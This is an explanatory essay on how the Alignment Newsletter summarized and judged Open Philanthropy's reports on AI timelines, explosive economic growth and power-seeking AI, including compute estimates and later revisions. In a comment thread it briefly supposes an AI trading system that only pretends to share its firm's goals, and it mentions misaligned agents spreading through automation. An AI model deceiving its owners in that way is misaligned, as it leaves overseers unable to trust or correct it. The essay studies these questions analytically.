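# How the Alignment Newsletter summarized and judged Open Philanthropy's worldview reports, 2020 to 2021

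## The newsletter, the grantmaker and the six reports

The Alignment Newsletter was a weekly email digest of research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their builders and users intend. Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, started it in April 2018 and wrote most of it until it stopped in July 2022. Between June 2020 and December 2021 it covered six reports, several hundred pages in all, from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on risks from advanced AI, among many other causes. The reports dealt with when transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) might arrive, whether AI could make the world economy grow far faster than it ever has, and whether humanity could lose control of its future to AI systems. For each report, the newsletter published a summary followed by a signed comment from somebody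 who knew the field.

An issue opened with a few highlights, went on to shorter items sorted by topic, and ended with news such as job openings and deadlines. Each item named the work, its authors and the person who summarized it. Opinions appeared below the summary in a separate paragraph, under a heading that named the person giving them, such as "Rohin's opinion". The summaries mostly state an author's claims without attributing each one, so a confident sentence in a summary doesn't show that Shah believed it. Some items had two opinions, and some had none from Shah.

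Shah's index, *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), lists issues from number 1, dated 9 April 2018, to number 173. Issues are usually cited in the form AN #121. After one year the newsletter had 889 subscribers, and just over half of them opened a typical issue. After three years it had 2,443, of whom about 39% opened a typical issue and about 4% clicked a link in it. Opens per issue therefore rose from roughly 450 to roughly 950, without any publicity. The newsletter had more than 2,600 subscribers by May 2022, according to the EA Forum's page on the *Alignment Newsletter*.

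The click rate had been 10 to 15% in the first year, and one reason Shah gave for the drop was that his summaries had improved. He distinguished "advertisements", which describe a paper's problem and findings so that readers can decide whether to read it, from "explanations", which also give the key ideas, with the jargon explained, so that readers don't have to read the paper. Over the years he moved towards explanations, and a few works got a whole issue to themselves.

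Longer summaries meant fewer of them, and Shah was open about choosing papers partly by how well they fitted his own understanding of alignment. In the spring of 2021 he told readers not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work, and added that when he felt lukewarm about a paper, talking to its authors almost always raised his opinion of it. Because reports were selected in this way, the newsletter's opinions of them were likely to lean favourable. The selection was also largely Shah's own, since more than half of the nine other people who could in theory contribute by then had stopped writing and the rest wrote only occasionally.

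The *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, Robert Miles's audio edition of Shah's newsletter, has no episodes between 23 January and 5 July 2022. In the issue that ended the gap, Shah apologised for it, said he had been busy and a bit tired of writing the newsletter, and hoped to continue without a fixed schedule. Only one more issue followed, on 21 July.

### What Open Philanthropy wanted to know

Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and its older research pages now carry a note about the former name. The authors and the newsletter used the old name.

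A grantmaker that wants its money to do as much good as possible has to take a position on questions that nobody can settle. David Roodman, in Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, lists some of them, such as how much to care about people in the far future or chickens today, what could extinguish civilization, and whether AI could surpass human intelligence. Open Philanthropy called research on such questions "worldview investigations", and the answers affect which grants make sense. A fair chance that AI will match human abilities within twenty years favours funding experiments on existing systems, while a negligible chance favours training people and building up the field. Tom Davidson (2021) says he wrote *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* to inform the organisation's work on reducing risks from advanced AI, one of its main areas.

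Four people wrote the six reports and drew on one another's work, so agreement between two of the reports is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, estimated the computing power that would suffice to match the human brain. He explains that Open Philanthropy wanted this number largely because the hardware needed to run an AI system is related to the hardware needed to train it. His colleague Ajeya Cotra was working on the training requirement, and her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) uses his estimate as an input. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, likewise starts from Roodman's work on economic history. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, thanks Cotra, Davidson and Roodman for input. Only Davidson's report on priors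 was designed to be mostly independent of the others, as a forecast that uses very little information about AI itself.

The reports are also very long. Cotra's runs to over 200 pages with its appendices, according to a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Davidson's growth report fills 95 pages when printed. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, says that she worked on her report mainly from about May 2019 to July 2020 and posted it that September, after an internal review. She posted it as a draft to get comments, and warned that many of the numbers were still in flux.

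Others also summarized the reports. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, wrote four posts condensing what he describes in *Forecasting transformative AI* as hundreds of pages devoted almost entirely to forecasting one number, the year transformative AI arrives. In *Biological Anchors*, his essay on Cotra's report, Scott Alexander described a "small cottage industry" of summaries. He named Karnofsky's and Shah's and drew on both for his own. A LessWrong user who linked to Davidson's growth report, under the title *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, also directed readers to Shah's summary. The newsletter therefore reached more people than the thousand or so who opened it.

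| Author | Question | Report published | Newsletter issue | Who summarized it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | What does the growth of the world economy since 10,000 BCE suggest about its future? | June 2020 | AN #105, June 2020 | Nicholas Joseph |
| Carlsmith | How much computing power is enough to do what the human brain does? | September 2020 | AN #118, September 2020 | Asya Bergal |
| Cotra | When will someone be able and willing to pay for training a transformative model? | September 2020 (draft) | AN #121, October 2020 | Shah |
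| Davidson | How likely is human-level AI by a given year, judging from little more than how long people have tried? | March 2021 | AN #145, April 2021 | Probably Shah |
| Davidson | Could AI make the world economy grow ten times faster? | June 2021 | AN #154, June 2021 | Shah |
| Carlsmith | Will AI systems that seek power permanently disempower humanity by 2070? | April 2021 (draft) | AN #170, December 2021 | Shah |

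The "probably" is there because Shah was writing most of the newsletter himself by April 2021. Other people certainly wrote two of the six summaries. Joseph and Shah each added an opinion on Roodman's report. Bergal gave the only opinion on the brain report, so that issue has no verdict from Shah on it.

The newsletter gave some of the six reports more prominence than others. Cotra's report filled an issue. Roodman's study, Davidson's report on growth and Carlsmith's report on power-seeking each led an issue and supplied all or part of its title. Carlsmith's brain report appeared well down the page in an issue whose highlights were about AI governance. For Roodman's study and the brain report, the newsletter summarized a blog post rather than the full technical document, which the author had already shortened and simplified for the post. Bergal said she hadn't yet finished the full brain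 report. She was summarizing Carlsmith's own summary, so some of his qualifications were bound to be lost.

The delay between a report and the issue covering it ranged from a couple of weeks or less for Davidson's report on growth to about eight months for Carlsmith's on power-seeking. Some of the reports were drafts, so the newsletter sometimes summarized a version that its author later changed. Shah warned in AN #121 that Cotra's numbers were from the draft as he had read it and might be out of date. In May 2022, five months after the newsletter covered his report, Carlsmith added a note to it saying that his estimate of the risk had risen.

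### How a summary was made, and who knew whom

Shah often posted his drafts as comments under the original article, with a "Planned summary for the Alignment Newsletter" followed by a "Planned opinion". An author who thought Shah had misread something could reply before the email went out. The text Alexander used for his essay was one of Shah's comments, and this practice explains why a newsletter item would exist as a comment.

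This is a decent safeguard for the summaries. Cotra or Davidson would quickly spot a wrong number or a missing step, and Shah had good reason to fix it. It is a weaker safeguard for the opinions, and might even do some harm, because it is harder to be blunt about work when its author is in the thread. Shah remarked that he usually thought better of papers after talking to their authors, which may be because he learnt what he had missed or because they persuaded him to be too generous.

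Shah also played a small part in one of the reports he later judged. Carlsmith thanks 22 people, including Shah and Bergal, for input on earlier stages of the power-seeking report. Being thanked did not imply support for the report, since the list also includes Nate Soares, whose critical response Shah summarized directly after the report in the same issue, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject. But Carlsmith had already had a chance to take in Shah's comments by the time Shah covered the report in December 2021, so Shah was not an outside reviewer.

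Bergal's connection to the grantmaker later became much closer. In October 2021 Open Philanthropy asked researchers to apply for grants for alignment work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. The newsletter credits the request to Bergal and Nick Beckstead, who had guided Carlsmith's power-seeking investigation. The request came thirteen months after Bergal's summary of the brain report, so it is better evidence of how small the field was than of a conflict of interest in September 2020. The newsletter also regularly passed on Open Philanthropy's calls for applicants, and gave the October 2021 request most of an issue.

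By June 2021 Shah worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which had a different kind of interest in the reports. It was trying to build the technology whose arrival they tried to date. The job gave him no obvious reason to flatter Open Philanthropy. Shah (2021), in *What economic growth theory has to say about transformative AI* (AN #154), states near the top that the views are his and not the company's.

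### Three terms

*Transformative AI* (TAI) is AI whose consequences are on the scale of the industrial revolution, whatever its abilities. Davidson's report on priors instead forecasts *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which he defines as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than the human would cost. The two could arrive years apart, so a forecast of one can't be used as a forecast of the other. A collection of specialised systems might transform the economy although none of them is general, and a general system might exist for a while before it changes much.

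*Gross world product* (GWP) is the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. The growth reports focus on how fast GWP rises, which can be expressed as the time it takes to double. At a steady annual growth rate *g*, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, or about 23 years at 3%. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, puts average growth since 1900 at about 3% a year.

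A *FLOP*, or floating point operation, is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in something like scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of computation, which is used to describe what training a system requires, and FLOP/s measures the speed needed to run it. Carlsmith gives two reference points from 2020. A V100 chip, which cost about $10,000, performs up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s (the newsletter writes this as 1e14), and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, performs around 4 × 10¹⁷. Running at full speed for a day, or 86,400 seconds, the V100 would perform about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, and uncertainties of two or three steps are common in these reports. A computer also needs memory and must move data in and out of it fast enough, but FLOP/s measures neither, and Carlsmith notes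 that his estimates don't cover them.

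## Timelines from the brain's computing power: Carlsmith and Cotra

The human brain is the one system known to have human-level intelligence, so forecasters have long asked when computers would match its processing power. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil both forecast human-level AI this way. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimated only how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. A philosopher by training, he consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods.

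Carlsmith put most weight on the *mechanistic method*, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's workings closely enough to reproduce what it can do. He estimated 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s by counting the electrical impulses that neurons send one another and the changes involved in learning. He argued that the brain's other signals would add little.

The *functional method* starts with the computing power needed to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. For the retina, Moravec's old estimates imply 10¹² to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain, while recent neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells imply 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. For the visual cortex, Carlsmith assumed that classifying images is 0.3% to 10% of what it does, which is close to a guess, and got 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. He took the cortex figures only as weak evidence that the mechanistic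 range isn't much too low.

The *limit method* uses physics to set an upper bound. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP's worth of work, as most of the experts Carlsmith asked thought very likely, then matching it would take at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The *communication method* compares how fast brains and computers move information. It gave estimates between 10¹⁴ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which Carlsmith hadn't vetted.

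Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, with less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. None of the methods finds the minimum, since an engineered system might do the same work with much less computing power. He also warned that the experts he consulted probably leaned towards low estimates.

In AN #118, Bergal called Carlsmith's reasoning extremely legible and disagreed with none of the estimates or conclusions. Her verdict wasn't fully independent, since Carlsmith thanks her for sharing her research on Landauer's principle.

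### From a brain to a date

A fast enough computer is no use without the software, and in machine learning developers get the software by training it. Training costs far more than running. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train. Cotra's report is mostly an attempt to estimate the training cost of a transformative model. For each future year, she then calculated the probability that this cost would be below the amount of computation somebody could and would pay for. (One sentence of Shah's summary has this comparison the wrong way round, though the rest makes the meaning clear.)

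Cotra started from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and raised it to 10¹⁶ for a model built with 2020 methods. The increase is a judgement call. An analysis by Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, had found human designs 100 to 1,000 times less energy-efficient than natural ones. But a useful model could do without many skills that our ancestors needed, and Cotra guessed that this lowered the requirement by a factor of ten. The energy comparison is weak support for such an important number. It comes from an eight-page document, and it helps only if engineers lag behind nature by a similar factor in very different fields. Repeating the comparison for the machines of 1950 or 2000 would be one way to test this.

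The next step is to convert computing speed into model size, measured in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If the model runs between 0.1 and 10 times a second, and each parameter accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP per run, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s corresponds to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ parameters. The median is 3 × 10¹⁴, about 1,700 times as many as in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

Bigger models need more data, and Cotra assumed that the number of data points *D* grows as a power of the number of parameters *P*, so that *D* = *K* × *P*^α. Theory suggested that α is 1, and experiments had given values from 0.37 to 1.39. She chose a median of 0.8, and with that value the fit to language models gives about 10¹³ data points.

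How long is a data point, though? A language model gets feedback on every word it predicts, while somebody running a research project may wait months to learn whether it worked. Cotra's *effective horizon*, *H*, is the time a model has to act before it gets one meaningful piece of feedback. Technically it is the shorter of the task's real length and 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, the rate at which later rewards lose value. With γ = 0.999, for instance, the effective horizon can't exceed 1,000 steps. At one step per second of subjective time, the training cost is:

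10¹⁶ FLOP per step × 10¹³ data points × *H* steps per data point = *H* × 10²⁹ FLOP

Cotra's own distributions centre on *H* × 10³⁰. Shah suspected the difference arose because he was multiplying medians and she was multiplying whole distributions.

*H* could range from one second to a billion seconds (32 years) for something like redoing evolution, so Cotra split this range into three paths. She added three paths that estimate the requirement in other ways, and weighted each path by how likely it was to be the one that works and needs the least compute.

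| Path | Basis of the estimate | Training cost with 2020 algorithms | Cotra's weight | Shah's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Feedback every 1 to 10³ seconds | 10³⁰ to 10³³ FLOP | 20% | 30% |
| Medium horizon | Feedback every 10³ to 10⁶ seconds | 10³³ to 10³⁶ | 30% | 40% |
| Long horizon | Feedback every 10⁶ to 10⁹ seconds | 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ | 15% | 10% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has information (7.5 × 10⁸) | Slightly above short horizon | 10% | 0% |
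| Lifetime | The brain's computation over 32 years | 10²⁴, before an upward adjustment | 5% | Not given |
| Evolution | The computation of all animal brains in evolutionary history | About 10⁴¹ | 10% | Not given |
| None of these | | | 10% | Not given |

The supply side got much less attention. Researchers had found that the computation needed for a fixed result on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to two to three years because researchers could not work as directly on a transformative model as they had on ImageNet. She projected that the number of FLOP a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years. She also projected that spending on the largest training run would rise from a few million dollars to $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years or so until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest country.

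Rough arithmetic shows why this leads to the middle of the century. Cotra starts from 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020, which would grow to about 7 × 10²⁰ by 2052. One percent of American output would by then be around $500 billion, enough to buy about 4 × 10³² FLOP. If algorithms had also become a thousand times more efficient, this would be equivalent to 4 × 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which covers the whole short-horizon path and most of the medium one.

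The median was 2052. Cotra rounded it to 2050 after guessing that the reasons for delay (missing data, unreliable models, a stall in research) and the reasons for speed (cheaper routes to transformative AI, systems with uneven abilities that are transformative anyway) roughly cancel. She thought the median could plausibly be as early as 2040 or as late as 2080. The full distribution in *Biological Anchors* has a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100.

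### Shah's four changes

Shah wrote in AN #121 that he "really liked" Cotra's report. He put his own numbers into her spreadsheet and, with a few changes, adopted the resulting graph as his forecast, which had a median of about 2055. He said he rarely adopted a model's output like this instead of just using it to inform his intuitions.

He dropped the genome path. Even if researchers found a kind of model that needed so few parameters, he saw no reason why the scaling laws measured on ordinary networks would apply to it. This seems right, but dropping the path changes little because it had only 10% of the weight.

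His second change moved weight from long horizons to short and medium ones. If a scientist takes a year to produce the equivalent of one data point, that is about 2,000 working hours at 40 hours a week, or 7 × 10⁶ seconds, which is only just inside the long-horizon range. Shah thought even a year was a big overestimate. His three horizon weights add up to 80%, so he must have left 20% for the lifetime, evolution and "none" rows, to which Cotra gave 25%. The argument is good, but it matters less than one would expect. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that the highest and lowest anchors cancel, so keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast.

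Third, Shah doubted that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025. If the whole project cost ten times as much as the final run, it would come to $10 billion, about 40% of Google's annual research budget at the time. He didn't rule this out, but it wasn't his median prediction. The best available comparison supports his doubt about the run but not about the budget. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost $400 million to train, according to an Epoch estimate cited in a comment under *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, an update of a later forecasting model by Davidson. OpenAI spent $7 billion on computation in 2024. That total covers more than one project, so it isn't quite comparable to Shah's $10 billion, but a company much smaller than Google was already spending close to the sum he found remarkably high. By January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *2025 impact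 report* (2026), AI companies were building individual data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars.

Last, Shah allowed more time for problems outside the model. Developers would have to make their systems aligned, robust and reliable before they could deploy them profitably, and a public backlash might delay deployment. For this reason alone, he would have moved the median to 2055 or 2060.

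In the comments, a reader disputed the part about alignment. The reader argued that a trading firm can make money from a system that only pretends to share the firm's goals, because profit is easy to measure and the firm can limit how much the system controls. Shah replied that even logistic regression, a simple statistical method, has had economic value, but that he was talking about transformative systems, where the possible damage is almost certainly not limited. He didn't see how a trading program could have an effect like the industrial revolution's. The reader answered that the firm might still find it profitable to keep investing without regard to safety right up until a catastrophe.

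Shah and the reader were partly arguing about different things. Shah may well be right that nobody would knowingly hand much of the economy to an unreliable system. But the size of the delay depends on whether companies stop or slow down before that point, and the reader had a reason to think they wouldn't. Revenue since then slightly supports the reader's view. Epoch AI puts AI companies' total 2025 revenue at tens of billions of dollars, and they earned this without solving alignment.

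### Why Shah agreed, and what Chinchilla did to the model

In 2022 Shah complained online that people kept expecting him to shorten his timelines after each new AI result. He could recall only two major changes of mind. One came after OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2 with simpler methods than he had thought possible. The other was adopting Cotra's timelines, which he said he did primarily because her report matched the model he already had, elaborated on it and worked out its consequences. His endorsement in AN #121 is therefore weak as independent confirmation of her report.

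The last issue of the newsletter, AN #173, revealed an odd feature of those calculations when it covered Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor, Gopher, and four times the training data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with the same amount of training computation. Earlier scaling laws had implied that a developer with ten times the computation should train a model 5.5 times larger on 1.8 times the data. The new result suggested multiplying both by about 3.2.

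Shah pointed out that needing more data per parameter delays transformative AI in Cotra's model, even though developers could now get more from the same budget, which should bring it closer. Cotra fixed the number of parameters by comparison with the brain, so more data per parameter means more compute for training. Chinchilla used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. At that ratio, a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs 6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, about 600 times the 10¹³ data points in Shah's summary. Cotra's range for α already allowed for data growing as fast as parameters, so her dates would move by less than the 600-fold increase suggests.

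Shah wasn't sure how to respond. One could also lower the estimate of how big a transformative model has to be, but he didn't think the reasoning behind that estimate had changed much, so perhaps the right update was towards later dates. A commenter suggested that the brain, too, might have too little data for its size. A longer childhood makes an animal more likely to die before it reproduces, so evolution may have favored a larger brain over a longer learning period. A smaller model with more data might then match the brain. Shah called this another reasonable way to update, but noted that brains may simply learn better from little data. Anchoring on size has a real weakness, since a discovery that makes capable AI cheaper can move the forecast later.

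### Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and Cotra's revision

Yudkowsky rejected the approach in late 2021. He argued that whoever built AGI would use a method Cotra couldn't describe, so her quantities might not apply to it. He also found it suspicious that her median was thirty years ahead, a common result for AI forecasts. Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the report works as a soft upper bound, because by the time the brute-force route is affordable, somebody will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. This bound doesn't depend on deep learning being the method that produces AGI.

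Yudkowsky answered this too, arguing that the brute-force route might not work at all. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would level off not far beyond GPT-3. This was his most testable claim, and it was wrong. Astral Codex Ten finds that the scaling laws have mostly held and that no new paradigm had displaced deep learning by early 2026. But Yudkowsky also expected AI well before 2050, and later evidence has made that look more likely.

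They also disagreed about precedent. Karnofsky, who gives Moravec's 1988 forecast as 2010 to 2020, thought it was impressively good for its kind. The forecast looks less good given that Moravec had moved his date to 2040 by 1999, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

In 2022, Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% and brought her median forward to 2040. She now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough for transformative AI, since the resulting systems could soon automate the rest of science. This lower bar made short horizons more plausible, which moved her forecast in the same direction as Shah's second change. She had also underestimated how many FLOP a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At one doubling every 2.5 years, that error amounts to about eight years of hardware progress.

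### The inputs in 2026

None of Shah's changes affected algorithmic progress, the input Cotra got most wrong. Her halving time of two to three years means algorithms become about 30% more efficient each year. Astral Codex Ten, using Epoch's data, puts the actual rate at 200%, or a threefold gain. Together with growth in physical computation, this made "effective compute" grow by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the 3.6 implied by Cotra's assumptions. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly close.

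Cotra had acknowledged that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of six image classifiers, which measured how much compute each needed to match a 2012 result. Progress on such an easy target turned out to be slower than progress at the frontier. Lengthening the halving time added to the error, but even the original 16 months works out at only 68% a year.

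Later estimates are higher still. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates a gain of about sixfold a year. The post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues for roughly sixtyfold on a different measure, how fast the compute needed to match an older model falls. Shah took part in the dispute over that measure and expected the true rate of catch-up to be lower than the figure the participants were trying to forecast. These estimates are very uncertain, but all are well above Cotra's.

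Physical computation also grew faster than she assumed, by about 3.6 times a year according to the figures in Astral Codex Ten. Her assumptions imply a little under three, partly because she ignored the lengthening of training runs. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. How close that is to Cotra's requirement depends almost entirely on the rate of algorithmic progress. After six years of progress at her rate, 10²⁶ FLOP is equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁶ with 2020 algorithms. At threefold a year the figure is 7 × 10²⁸, and at sixfold it is 5 × 10³⁰, just inside the short-horizon range.

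Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's later model gives AGI in 2030 with corrected inputs, but those inputs explain only part of the shift. In *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, Epoch's figures move the date for full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift comes from a guess about how much AI research the systems of 2024 could automate. Nobody knows whether transformative AI needs a model as big as a brain, and better inputs don't test that central assumption. The lifetime path looks more plausible than it did in 2020, when Cotra gave it 5% partly because it implied that transformative AI should already be close. Models trained on less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about a hundred times what a brain uses in 32 years, now do work that takes skilled people hours.

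METR, which evaluates AI models, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is about 10⁵ seconds, which would fall in the middle of Cotra's medium-horizon range. But METR's time horizon is the length of a task that a model can finish, while Cotra's effective horizon is the wait for feedback in training. A model that learned from frequent feedback might still manage long tasks, in which case the short-horizon path, which needs less computing power, would be the right one. METR's results don't show which path the laboratories are on, because they don't include how the laboratories trained their models.

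## Forecasts from history and growth theory: Roodman and Davidson

Cotra's forecast depends on how large a model has to be to match a brain, which nobody knows. Roodman and Davidson tried to forecast without this number. Roodman extrapolated the growth of the world economy since 10,000 BCE. Davidson asked what growth theory predicts if AI can do people's work and, separately, how likely such AI is to exist by a given year.

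### A curve that reaches infinity

Roodman's data begin with 4 million people living on about $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars, for a gross world product (GWP) of $1.6 billion. By 2019, GWP had reached $73.6 trillion. The early doublings took millennia and the latest took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019, whereas under exponential growth GWP would have doubled at regular intervals.

A power law fits much better. The figures in Roodman's post for Coefficient Giving imply roughly this curve:

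GWP ∝ 1 / (2047 − year)^1.8

Each time the time left before 2047 falls by 90%, GWP grows about 60-fold, as it does from $500 trillion in 2037 to about $31 quadrillion at the start of 2046. Each doubling takes about 32% of the time left, so a doubling that starts in 10,000 BCE takes nearly 3,900 years and one that starts in 2019 takes nine. Because each doubling uses only part of the time left, infinitely many fit before 2047, and the curve goes to infinity there.

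Nobody expects output to become infinite. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and, apparently as a joke, gave Friday 13 November 2026 as the date when population would become infinite. That date has now passed. Population growth peaked in 1968 and then fell by half.

But the power law is also a special case of standard growth models, if the economy can invest in technology as it invests in factories. Roodman gives an example that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and one unit of output. If a generation's investment doubles all four, the extra labour, capital and skills double output, and the extra technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each input rises by 4 instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Tripling every input multiplies output by 9, to 36. Growth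 speeds up because better technology makes all the other inputs more productive.

Roodman also built a random version of the model, in which shocks such as plagues and wars push output off its path and affect everything that follows. He hoped that this would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable, but it remained almost certain. Starting from 2019, the median date of the explosion to infinity was 2047, give or take 16 years. If the model itself is right, the chance that the explosion never comes is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

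Roodman used the random version to test the model. For each date, he fitted it to the earlier data only, simulated many paths forward, and checked where actual GWP fell among them. If the model were right, the results would be spread evenly between the 0th and 100th percentiles. Instead, 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th, and all four data points since 1990 were low. In AN #105, Joseph put the last 30 years at around the 25th percentile and explained that any model will sometimes miss, but a good one shouldn't keep missing in the same direction.

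Joseph was surprised by Roodman's results and unsure what to conclude. The power law fits the long run and an exponential fits the past 70 years quite well, and he couldn't tell which, if either, should guide a forecast. Shah was more easily persuaded, and concluded that the explosive growth people imagine in discussions of AI risk is plausible "despite how crazy it initially sounds", though it would stop at some limit, possibly far beyond today's economy. The two opinions are compatible, because a curve can make explosive growth plausible without giving a usable date for it. Joseph's doubt matters more to anyone who wants to use 2047 as a forecast.

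Davidson had more specific doubts, which he explains in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. He first thought Roodman had the better theory, because standard forecasts assume that technology improves at a constant rate, while models meant to explain that improvement seemed to produce steady growth only by coincidence. He changed his mind because of *semi-endogenous* models, in which technology comes from research and research needs ever more people to keep up its pace. These models account for both the acceleration before 1900 and the steady growth since. Roodman's model differs from them mainly in assuming that more output leads to more people. This stopped being true around 1880, when fertility began to fall even as people got richer.

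Economic growth may have come in separate phases, with farming and then industry each starting a faster one, rather than accelerating smoothly. Karnofsky considers this in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, and thinks it would weaken his case for a coming explosion only a little. He cites a 2000 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, who modelled history as a series of such phases and found that the economy could double about every two weeks in the next one. Karnofsky admits that there is no strong reason to expect the phases to follow a pattern. Hanson's estimate is even less secure than Roodman's because it has only two transitions to draw on.

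### Replacing the missing people

In his growth report, Davidson considers whether GWP could grow by 30% a year, ten times the recent rate. Shah (2021), in *What economic growth theory has to say about transformative AI*, summarizes the report as a comparison of three stories. In the ignorance story, nobody understands growth well enough to forecast it, and since the rate has risen by orders of magnitude before, another tenfold rise can't be ruled out. The standard story extends the 2 to 3% growth of the past century, perhaps with a gradual slowdown. The explosive story relies on a feedback loop in which more output leads to more inputs, which lead to still more output.

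For most of history, new ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The demographic transition broke this loop, because families stopped having more children as they got richer. AI systems that generate ideas would restore it, because anyone with money can build more of them.

A simple model shows why this is so powerful. Let *A* be the stock of ideas and *L* the number of workers, and let ideas grow at the rate *L*/*A*^β, where β is positive because each new idea is harder to find than the last. If the workforce grows at a steady rate *n*, the growth rate of ideas settles at *n*/β, which is ordinary exponential growth. If the workforce stops growing, their growth rate falls towards zero.

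If all the workers are AI systems that produce *A* × *L*, and their owners spend a share *s* of this output on more AI systems, the workforce grows at the rate *sA*, which rises with every new idea. The growth rate of ideas approaches *sA*/(1 + β), which keeps rising whatever the value of β. This is why Davidson wasn't convinced by the objection that ideas are getting harder to find, which in such models delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it.

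According to Shah's summary, most growth models predict explosive growth once AI can replace human workers. Economists have mostly failed to find models that robustly produce exponential growth when population grows slowly, so the steady growth of the past century may be the anomaly.

Davidson found three objections partly convincing:

- There is no sign of accelerating growth yet, which counts against an explosion in the next couple of decades, though less against one by 2100.
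- A few essential tasks that AI can't do might hold back the whole economy.
- Growth might have to wait for experiments, raw materials or people's adjustment to new technology.

Shah's opinion mostly concerned what the report meant for alignment. Economists think of AI as automation, while alignment researchers often imagine a superintelligent agent pursuing a goal. He preferred the automation frame for predicting how companies will use AI and the agent frame for understanding how a system might come to pursue the wrong thing. He noted that several newer accounts of catastrophe combine the two, starting with a misaligned agent, as older accounts did, but having it enter the world through ordinary automation. He also pointed out that the feedback loop is the economist's version of recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI could repeatedly make itself smarter.

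Some growth models divide the economy into many tasks and suggest, though not conclusively, that different AI systems will do them. He concluded that it didn't seem very useful to teach such systems humanity's "true values", since their jobs would have little to do with those values. This assumes specialised systems, but the leading companies have instead sold general models that do many kinds of work. A general model can still be doing a narrow job at any one time, so the argument still partly applies.

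Shah warned that he wasn't an economist and was more likely than usual to have made a mistake. He didn't give his own view of how likely explosive growth was.

### An economist's objections

Benjamin Jones had written about AI and growth with fellow economists Philippe Aghion and Chad Jones before he reviewed Davidson's report. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, he praised the report's clarity and balance but thought 30% growth "very unlikely".

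Jones first attacked the argument from precedent, which holds that growth could rise tenfold again because it already rose from perhaps 0.3% a year to 3%. If ancient growth was really 0.03%, he objected, the factor was a hundred, and if it was zero, the factor was infinite. He thought history robustly shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson accepted that the ratio is sensitive to the starting figure, but replied that an economist in 1600 could have used Jones's reasoning to dismiss 3% growth and would have been wrong. This reply counts against ruling out 30% growth without looking into it, but it is not evidence that such growth will happen.

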